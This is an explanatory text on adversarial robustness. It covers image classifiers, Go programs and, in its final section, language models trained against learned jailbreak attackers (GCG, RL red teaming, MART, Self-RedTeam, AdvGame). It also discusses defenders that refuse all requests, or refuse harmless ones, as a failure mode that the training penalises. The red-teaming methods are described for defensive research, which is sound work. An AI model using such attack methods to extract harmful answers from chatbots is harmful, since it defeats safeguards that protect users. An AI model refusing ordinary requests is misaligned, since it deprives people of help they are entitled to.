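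Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that this simple bound could beat more sophisticated ones if training used a suitable loss and a careful schedule. The bound is weak for most networks, but training adjusts the network until the bound is tight. In the two-copy example, suppose the network multiplies both copies by a weight $w$. The interval bound is $2w - 0.5$ for positive $w$, so training can obtain a certificate by reducing $w$ below 0.25. The smaller weight does no harm here, but in a real network the same pressure also shrinks weights that the classifier needs, which lowers its accuracy.

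Training on tighter bounds does not generally produce better networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to how smoothly the loose bounds vary with the weights. Current methods combine the two sides of the inner problem by finding an attack with PGD, computing interval bounds, and training on a weighted average of the two resulting leads. A weight of 0 on the bounds gives adversarial training, and a weight of 1 gives pure interval training.

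After training, a slower, more exact verifier checks the network using branch and bound. This method splits the problem into two cases, one where an undecided ReLU is on and one where it is off, bounds each case separately, and keeps splitting the cases it cannot settle. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so De Palma limits verification to ten minutes per image.

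### The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

De Palma adds a teacher to this recipe, a PGD-trained network whose internal features the certified network is trained to imitate. The table compares teachers and certified networks with the same seven-layer architecture on CIFAR-10. The teachers' certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images.

| Network | Budget per pixel | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
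|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified student | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| PGD-trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified student | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| PGD-trained teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

The teacher helps mainly at the smaller budget, where it raises certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy by nearly two points. De Palma reports these as the best results for certified training of ReLU networks.

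At 8/255, the best model in Robey and colleagues' comparison had already reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023, twice the student's certified accuracy. A perfect verifier could close at most 1.4 points of this gap, the difference between the student's accuracy under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy. Another 5 points separate the student from its teacher under AutoAttack, which is roughly the accuracy lost by making the network verifiable. The remaining 29 points separate the teacher from the best model, which is far larger and was trained partly on generated images.

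Those 29 points are still partly due to certification. Bounds tend to get looser with every layer, and exact verification can take exponentially longer on larger networks, so researchers can't just apply the same method to the leading architectures. Clean accuracy drops even more than robust accuracy, with a 23-point gap between teacher and student at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this budget, since networks with a different design do better.

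These alternatives are Lipschitz networks, whose layers limit how much a change in their input can change their output. In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the logits by at most $r$. In the ℓ2 norm, one logit's lead over another can therefore shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$. If the true label leads by 0.5, no input change smaller than about 0.35 can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that such a certificate takes a single forward pass, and that ten years of better layers have narrowed the gap between certified and empirical robustness.

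Lipschitz networks have also become much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and reports up to 8% higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz models at a budget of 1. That budget is small in the ℓ2 norm, which these certificates suit best. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows each value to change by about 0.7/255, less than a tenth of the usual per-pixel budget on CIFAR-10.

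## Attacks of a kind the classifier was not trained on

A certificate or a low worst-case loss applies only to changes within its perturbation set. Adversarial training covers only the part of that set that its attack can search.

A new attack can therefore beat a robustly trained classifier for three different reasons:

- It searches the same perturbation set more thoroughly than the training attack did.
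- It uses a different norm, which allows different changes.
- It makes a kind of change that no norm describes well, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colours, adding snow or covering part of it with a patch.

### A better search of the same set

In the ℓ∞ norm, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost about four points of accuracy when they gave PGD more steps and restarts. In the ℓ1 norm, a better search can lower accuracy far more. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ1 PGD with a budget of 12. The network held up reasonably well against that attack, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added attacks that use no gradients.

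One difficulty with ℓ1 is that each steepest step of PGD changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) designed SLIDE, an attack that changes many of the pixels with the largest gradients at once. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with SLIDE, at a budget of about 7.8, kept 66.2% accuracy under all their ℓ1 attacks, some of which used no gradients. Maini and colleagues also changed several pixels per step, so SLIDE alone does not explain the difference. Their larger budget may be part of the reason.

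If a classifier fails on changes that training allowed but the training attack did not find, it needs a stronger training attack rather than a new objective. A better search of the allowed set cannot help against changes outside it.

### Two norms that exclude each other

Adding the missing changes to the perturbation set and training again cannot always make the classifier robust, as a small example shows. Suppose an input has 101 features and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. The first feature equals $y$, and the other 100 each equal $0.1y$.

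An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, but can only lower the first feature from 1 to 0.8. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the first feature from 1 to −1, but if it attacks the weak features instead, it can only lower their sum from 10 to 8. A classifier that relies on the first feature therefore withstands the ℓ∞ attacker but not the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the weak features.

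| Classifier | Errors under ℓ∞, budget 0.2 | Errors under ℓ1, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first feature alone | 0% | 100% |
| Uses the sum of the 100 weak features | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% |

No deterministic classifier withstands both attackers. The ℓ∞ attacker can reach the point (0.8, −0.1, …, −0.1) from class +1 by lowering every feature by 0.2, and the ℓ1 attacker can reach it from class −1 by raising the first feature by 1.8. Whichever label the classifier gives this point, one of the two attackers fools it.

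Randomising the classifier's answer does not help. If the classifier answers +1 at this point with probability $p$, the ℓ∞ attacker succeeds on class +1 with probability at least $1-p$, and the ℓ1 attacker succeeds on class −1 with probability at least $p$. The mirror-image point (−0.8, 0.1, …, 0.1) gives the same result with the classes swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50% for every classifier, and a classifier that ignores its input achieves 50%.

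Tramèr and Boneh prove the same bound for noisier data, in which the first feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow normal distributions with means of $\pm\eta$. The ℓ∞ budget is $2\eta$, just enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, and the ℓ1 budget is again 2. They call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when no classifier can do better than guessing against both.

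The conflict depends on the budgets. A linear classifier that gives each weak feature a weight of 1 and the first feature a weight of $w$ has a margin of $w + 10$ on a clean input. The ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by $0.2(w+100)$, so the margin stays positive only if $w$ is above 12.5. The ℓ1 attacker lowers it by $2w$, so $w$ must be below 10. With an ℓ1 budget of 1.7 instead of 2, the upper limit rises to about 14.3, and a weight of 13 withstands both attackers.

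Robustness to rotations and small shifts of the image conflicts with robustness to ℓ∞ changes in a similar way. If the features are pixels in a grid, a shift can move the strong pixel to any of $N$ positions. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel can resist ℓ∞ changes but fails when the pixel moves. Ignoring all $N$ positions and using only the remaining weak pixels avoids this problem, but ℓ∞ changes can reverse every one of those pixels. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error in this setting is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N$ is 49.

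They point out that these data are much simpler than real images, so the theorems don't show that real classifiers face the same conflict, and experiments are needed to test that.

### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against two or three attacks together in two ways. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results. Both require computation that grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

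The table shows their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each column, the attacker picks whichever of two methods works on the image. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, and the spatial attacks rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The bottom row gives the most a network could achieve if it matched the specialist networks on each attack.

| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
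|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on both attacks helps a great deal, leaving a shortfall of only about five points. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data. If the attacks could have moved images with different labels to the same point, as in the worked example, no network could have reached 100% against perfect attacks. So the trade-off on CIFAR-10 looks more like a failure to generalise to new images than a direct conflict between the two attacks.

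Maini and colleagues argue that the "max" strategy also searches badly. Its objective is the right one, the highest loss over the union of the perturbation sets:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\delta \,\in\, \Delta_\infty \cup \Delta_2 \cup \Delta_1} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

But it looks for the maximum with three separate PGD runs, none of which can use what the others find. Their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the norms within a single run. Each step of the attack works as follows:

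1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current change $\delta$.
2. For each norm, take the steepest step in that norm and project the result back into that norm's perturbation set.
3. Compare the losses of the three candidates and continue from the highest.

The attack can switch norms at every step and still ends inside one of the three sets. It also saves computation because the three candidates share one gradient, and only their losses need separate evaluation.

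The next table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with attack budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The last column uses the worst result for each image across all the attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
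| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD loses 2.7 points of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.2 points on clean images, but gains 37 points under ℓ1 attacks. This is a good trade-off for anyone who cannot be sure which norm an attacker will use. With a sample of 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the ℓ1 gain is clear but the small losses are uncertain.

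In the single-norm rows, ℓ∞ training also gives almost as much ℓ2 robustness as ℓ2 training does. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, moves each value by only 0.009, well within the ℓ∞ budget. ℓ∞ training helps much less against ℓ1 attacks, where a budget of 12 can change a dozen values completely.

MNIST was harder, although people often treat it as solved. The best single-norm networks had 90.3%, 69.2% and 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, respectively. Against all three, MSD training reached 58.4%, "max" 42.1% and "avg" 34.9%. MSD was also less sensitive to its settings. About 40% of its training runs passed 50% accuracy, whereas only a tenth of the "max" runs passed 40%.

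Part of the problem on MNIST is gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had found that their ℓ∞-trained network compares each pixel with a threshold that an ℓ∞ attacker can't push it across. Tramèr and Boneh explain that an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a single dark pixel past the threshold, but below it the network's output doesn't depend on the pixel, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD therefore fails, while attacks that use only the network's predictions succeed. Networks trained with PGD against all three norms also learnt to threshold pixels, which lowers the training loss without making them robust. Maini and colleagues found fewer of these thresholds in the MSD network.

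An attacker can also combine methods, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted ℓ∞ change. Against a linear classifier, combining two norms doesn't help the attacker. If the full attacks lower the margin by $a$ and $b$, a mixture with a fraction $\beta$ of the first and $1-\beta$ of the second lowers it by $\beta a + (1-\beta)b$, which is never more than the larger of the two. Networks behaved similarly in Tramèr and Boneh's tests, where mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts did much more damage, reducing accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the networks had trained on both kinds of attack.

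### Tests with attacks held out of training

Defenders can't list every attack in advance, so the more realistic test uses attacks that were not used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks, most of them against a single attack at a single strength, and tested them with eight attacks. Their main dataset was ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Besides attacks bounded by the three norms, they used elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of the image, fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise. Each attack uses PGD or a similar method to adjust details, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to cause an error.

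A budget for snow is not comparable with a budget for warping, so they score each attack relative to a specialist:

$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths}}{\text{sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack}}$$

A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate under an attack as networks trained on that attack. The overall score, mUAR, averages these scores over six attacks, excluding ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which defenders may train on. The table shows selected networks, with budgets on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

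| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under ℓ∞ | Score under six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16, and ℓ2, budget 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on one attack helps against others. Training with a modest ℓ∞ budget triples the score on the held-out attacks and lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points. ℓ2 training raises the score even more. It improves resistance to warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like ℓ2 changes, but not to fog.

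But more training on the same attack can make a classifier less robust to other attacks. As the ℓ∞ budget rises from 4 to 32, the ℓ∞ score rises by 16 points, so testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would show steady progress. Over the same range, the held-out score falls by more than 10 points, and the score against ℓ2 attacks falls from 73.6 to 41.9.

Raising the ℓ2 budget from 1,200 to 2,400 adds 3.9 points to the held-out score but lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Most of the training attacks took ten steps per batch. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best score by only 0.2.

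Some methods that take less compute helped without using any attacks in training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised an ImageNet network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy slightly. That held-out score is still far below those of adversarially trained networks.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark in a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The new benchmark has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and its main score is the average accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset under eight of them. One attack overlays a wood-grain pattern on the picture, another covers it with coloured polygons, and another splits it into bands and shifts their colours. Defenders may not train on these attacks and must give the attacker full access to gradients. A study with human viewers checked that the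 attacked images keep their meaning at the strength used.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average over eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training (8/255) | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training (budget 5) | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training (4/255) | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
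| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger starting point than ℓ∞ training, but in this table its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Under that attack, the ℓ2 network has 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞ network has 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2 network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞ network 10.4%.

They also conclude that general progress in computer vision has made models somewhat more robust to unforeseen attacks, but not to attacks bounded by the usual norms. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 but beats both adversarially trained ResNets on the eight new attacks. Scale and better pretraining account for much of this improvement. Adversarial training still helps modern networks. A ConvNeXt network with 89 million weights averages 9.7% after ordinary training, while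 one of about the same size averages 22.3% after ℓ∞ training, though its clean accuracy is about eight points lower.

An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks will use the one that works best, so the averages overstate how accurate all these networks would be against such an attacker. The last column gives an upper limit on that accuracy. Even the best network in the table would get fewer than one image in seven right.

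### Wider and perceptual perturbation sets

Another response is to choose a perturbation set that includes many kinds of change from the start. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), a method by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, defines the set by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The estimate comes from the hidden activations $h$ of an image classifier, so the set consists roughly of all images $x'$ with

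$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le \varepsilon$$

Pixels may change a lot as long as the activations do not, so the set can include shifts in colour or texture that a pixel norm would rule out. The inner problem is otherwise the same, and PAT still needs the computation to attack every batch. The estimate comes from a neural network, which has adversarial examples of its own, so images that are close by this measure may not always look similar to people.

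Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT with ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Against the unforeseen attacks, the best network trained on an ordinary norm averaged 22.6% accuracy, and the one trained with PAT averaged 26.2%. Adding a penalty on variance in the network's higher-level features raised PAT's average to 29.5%. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal had proposed this penalty in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). These gains are modest, and the networks still misclassify most attacked images.

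The set of allowed changes can also reflect where people look. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue that an attacker's changes can be noticeable as long as they don't arouse suspicion, and that viewers pay little attention to the background. Their attack allows large changes in the background and small ones in the foreground, and a term in its objective discourages changes that would draw the eye to the background. In one experiment, the ℓ2 budget was 20 for the background and 2 for the foreground. They report that the attack defeats networks trained on ordinary PGD, and that training on the new attack restores much of the robustness with a fairly small loss of clean accuracy.

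Networks trained this way also resisted ordinary PGD about as well as PGD-trained networks did. This makes sense, because the new set still contains every ℓ2 change of size 2 or less. Replacing one norm with another may leave out the old attacks.

Another option is a learned attacker. Madaan, Shin and Hwang train a noise generator alongside the classifier to make the classifier robust to several norms at once. Kaufmann and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their unforeseen attacks to 51.1%. They compare this with 21.4% for the best single-norm training, but elsewhere they report 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained network with the same architecture, so the gain could be closer to 5 points than to 30.

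Two simpler changes did about as well and also improved clean accuracy. Adding PixMix, a data augmentation method, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised average accuracy on the same benchmark from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Training on a dataset a thousand times larger, generated by a diffusion model, gave an average of 51.2% and a clean accuracy of 95.2%. The corresponding ℓ2 network without the extra data averaged 45.8%, with a clean accuracy of 82.3%. That network was trained against larger perturbations, so the generated images may not account for all of the difference in clean accuracy.

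### New opponents for defended Go programs

Image benchmarks use attacks that people designed. In tests on the board game Go, the attackers are trained networks, and a new one can be trained after each defence. The defender is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

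Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a trained opponent could beat an undefended KataGo in 97% of games. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it, but it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the threat. Human players can learn to use this "cyclic" attack and can easily learn to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

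- KataGo's developer had added hand-written positions from the cyclic attack to its training games, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo learnt from a mixture of games against itself and, in 18% of cases, against the latest attacker. Then they trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
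- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. An attacker could run the defender's network on any position but not see its weights or gradients. It learnt by playing many games against a frozen copy of the defender.

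| Defence | New attacker's method | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
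| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new attacker. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation used to train its victim. The figure was 26% for the last attacker in the nine-round series and less than 5% for the separately trained attacker.

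The defences worked against the attackers they had trained on. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo with a moderate amount of search soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker, and it kept beating the older ones. The new attackers mostly won with variations on the same trick, such as a longer ring or fewer stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, but what KataGo had learnt about one shape did not carry over to the next.

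This result is in one respect harsher than those on images. The rules of Go allow the same moves in training and in testing, so the new attackers found better strategies without having more moves to choose from. The two-norm conflict does not apply either, because Go is a zero-sum game in which perfect play would be robust to every opponent. The failure must therefore come from what the program learnt in training.

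The defences still helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker nearly always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program at that setting. Attackers needed more computation to beat the defended programs, and with hand-written positions they won less often at high levels of search.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but that an attacker who can adapt has the advantage. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The obstacle is the computation needed to train the attackers, which in the nine-round defence was 18 times that needed to train the defender. They therefore call for attackers that are more varied and take less computation to train. They also suggest training against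 a population of different opponents, since self-play gives a program only one opponent, which shares all its weaknesses.

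## Language models trained against learned attackers

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway, usually by disguising the request. Developers call the search for such prompts red teaming. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models to do this and used the prompts they find to train more robust chatbots, an approach similar to joint training with image classifiers.

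### What replaces the norm, the gradient and the label

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike a pixel, which can be made slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced with a different token. A limit on the number of changed tokens would be a poor definition of a small change, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. Most researchers instead let the attacker rewrite a seed request freely, as long as the new prompt keeps the seed's intent.

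An image of a 3 has one correct label, but a request to a language model can have many acceptable replies. A judge, usually another language model, therefore replaces the label and classifies each reply as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful reply. It depends on the judge as well as the attack, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable.

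The attacker also cannot take small steps along a gradient. One method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest promising token swaps, tests them and repeats. It needs white-box access and usually produces ungrammatical strings. This kind of search is slow. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier defence that sometimes needed hours for each attack.

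Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs no gradient from the target. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that lead to high scores.

### The first learned attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. Their attacker started as the same language model the chatbot was built on, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Before further training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them got an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word.

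This happened despite a penalty meant to prevent it. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and successful as questions paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. The attacker and the humans still found different failures. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning.

Perez and colleagues suggested fixes such as removing examples from the chatbot's training data and blocking certain phrases. Later researchers trained the target model directly on the attacks.

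### What the attacker and the defender are rewarded for

Let $\rho$ be the attacker, which turns a seed $s$ into a prompt $x$, and $\pi$ the defender, which replies with $y$. In the form used by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the two objectives are

$$\max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{att}}(s,x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\rho(x|s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x|s)}\Big], \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{def}}(s,x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

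Here $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are frozen reference models, usually the versions from before training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its reference. The attacker's reward usually combines several terms:

- Success pays for a harmful reply to a harmful seed. In most recent designs, it also pays for a refusal of a harmless one.
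- Faithfulness pays for keeping the seed's intent. An attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender increasingly drifted from its seeds, and its faithfulness fell to about 60%.
- Fluency keeps the prompts readable, and the KL penalty usually provides it. Without it the attacker could drift towards strings that no user would type and that a simple filter can catch.
- Diversity pays for attacks unlike earlier ones, since a defender that meets only one trick learns to resist only that trick.

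The defender needs a reward for helping with harmless requests as well as one for safety. Otherwise its best strategy is to refuse everything.

The KL penalty also preserves some diversity, but it makes the attacker write the highest-reward prompts less often. The best attacker under this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to $\rho_{\text{ref}}(x|s)\,e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose there are only two prompts. The reference model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, and they earn average rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. With $\beta=1$, the trained attacker writes the second prompt only 14% of the time. This rises to 86% with $\beta=0.1$ and 100% with no penalty.

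### One round of attack and retraining

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, alternated between attack and defence for four rounds. Both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter language model, which had learnt to follow instructions but had little safety training. About 1,700 human-written attack prompts taught the attacker to produce variations. Each round then has five steps:

1. The attacker reads prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
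2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. If an answer scores low on safety, its prompt becomes a training example for the attacker, paired with the older prompt that inspired it.
5. If an answer scores high on both safety and helpfulness, the target trains on it.

The helpfulness score discourages blanket refusals. In one case, the target's bare refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it did not enter the training data.

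The table gives the share of prompts that got an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model. People wrote both sets of test prompts.

| Target model | Ge and colleagues' test prompts | Anthropic's test prompts | New prompts from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 31.4% | 26.7% | – |
| Round 1 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| Round 2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 31.9% |
| Round 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
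| Round 4 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

In the second round, the attacker's success rate rose slightly even though the target had become safer on both test sets, so the attacker must have improved too. By the fourth round, too few attacks succeeded to provide much new training data, and the researchers stopped. Since the first round, the target's helpfulness score had fallen by 3% to 4% on one test and had barely changed on another.

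The same safety model selected the training data and graded the result, so the target model could have learnt to exploit its errors. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on the first test set, from 17.2% unsafe answers to 8.0%. They also rated MART less safe than Llama 2-Chat, which gave 4.2% unsafe answers and whose developers had used more than 350 human red-teamers over several months.

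Ge and colleagues also tried GCG as the source of attacks. It caused the most harmful replies in the first round, but its success collapsed once the target had trained on it, and the target became only slightly safer on ordinary prompts. The target could easily recognise GCG's odd strings, much as image classifiers trained on FGSM learn to recognise that attack.

### Self-play with a single model

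In MART, the defender trains on a batch of attacks that stays fixed until the next round. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam instead updates both sides continuously, using one model with the same weights for both roles. Each game starts with a harmful or harmless seed prompt. The model reasons privately and rewrites the seed as the attacker, then replies as the defender, seeing only the rewritten prompt. A judge labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. These labels determine the rewards, and the model learns from both roles at once.

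The underlying game is zero-sum:

$$\min_{\rho}\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward $r$ lies between −1 and 1, and is negative for unsafe replies. Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, no prompt gets a reply with a negative reward. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always gets a reward of 0. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium reward is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

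This guarantee covers safety only as the reward model measures it, and nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium. Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium. Suppose no reply to some prompt scores above 0. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. In practice, Self-RedTeam takes half of its seeds from harmless requests and penalises the defender for refusing them.

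The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are public sets of attack prompts, and the training seeds came from the plain requests in WildJailbreak. "Chat data" means extra training on ordinary conversations. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model.

| Training | HarmBench success | WildJailbreak success | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
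|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks and chat data | 8.4% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 4.6% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play and chat data | 6.4% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 3.1% | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

With the same chat data, training against attacks that changed during training left the model more robust than training against fixed attacks. Self-play alone made it even more robust but much worse at conversation. The version without private reasoning resisted attacks better than the recommended version and was nearly as good at conversation, so the main benefit of private reasoning on this model was fewer needless refusals.

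Self-play also helped the attacker use a wider range of tactics. Against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the trained attacker's prompts. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender kept learning to resist whichever one worked best.

### Two models with different goals

Paulus and colleagues object to two features of Self-RedTeam. They argue that a defender is unsafe to deploy if the same weights can write harmful attacks when asked. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which causes no harm. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models and gives each its own objective, as Robey and colleagues did for image classifiers. Gibberish meets neither objective. For a harmful seed, the attacker is trained to make the defender comply, and the defender is trained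 to give a safe alternative. For a harmless seed, the attacker is trained to make the defender avoid answering, and the defender is trained to help.

In AdvGame, the attacker writes two prompts for each seed, and the defender gives two replies to each prompt. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt and then the more successful prompt, and the attacker and defender both learn to prefer the winners. AdvGame uses comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at giving one text a consistent score.

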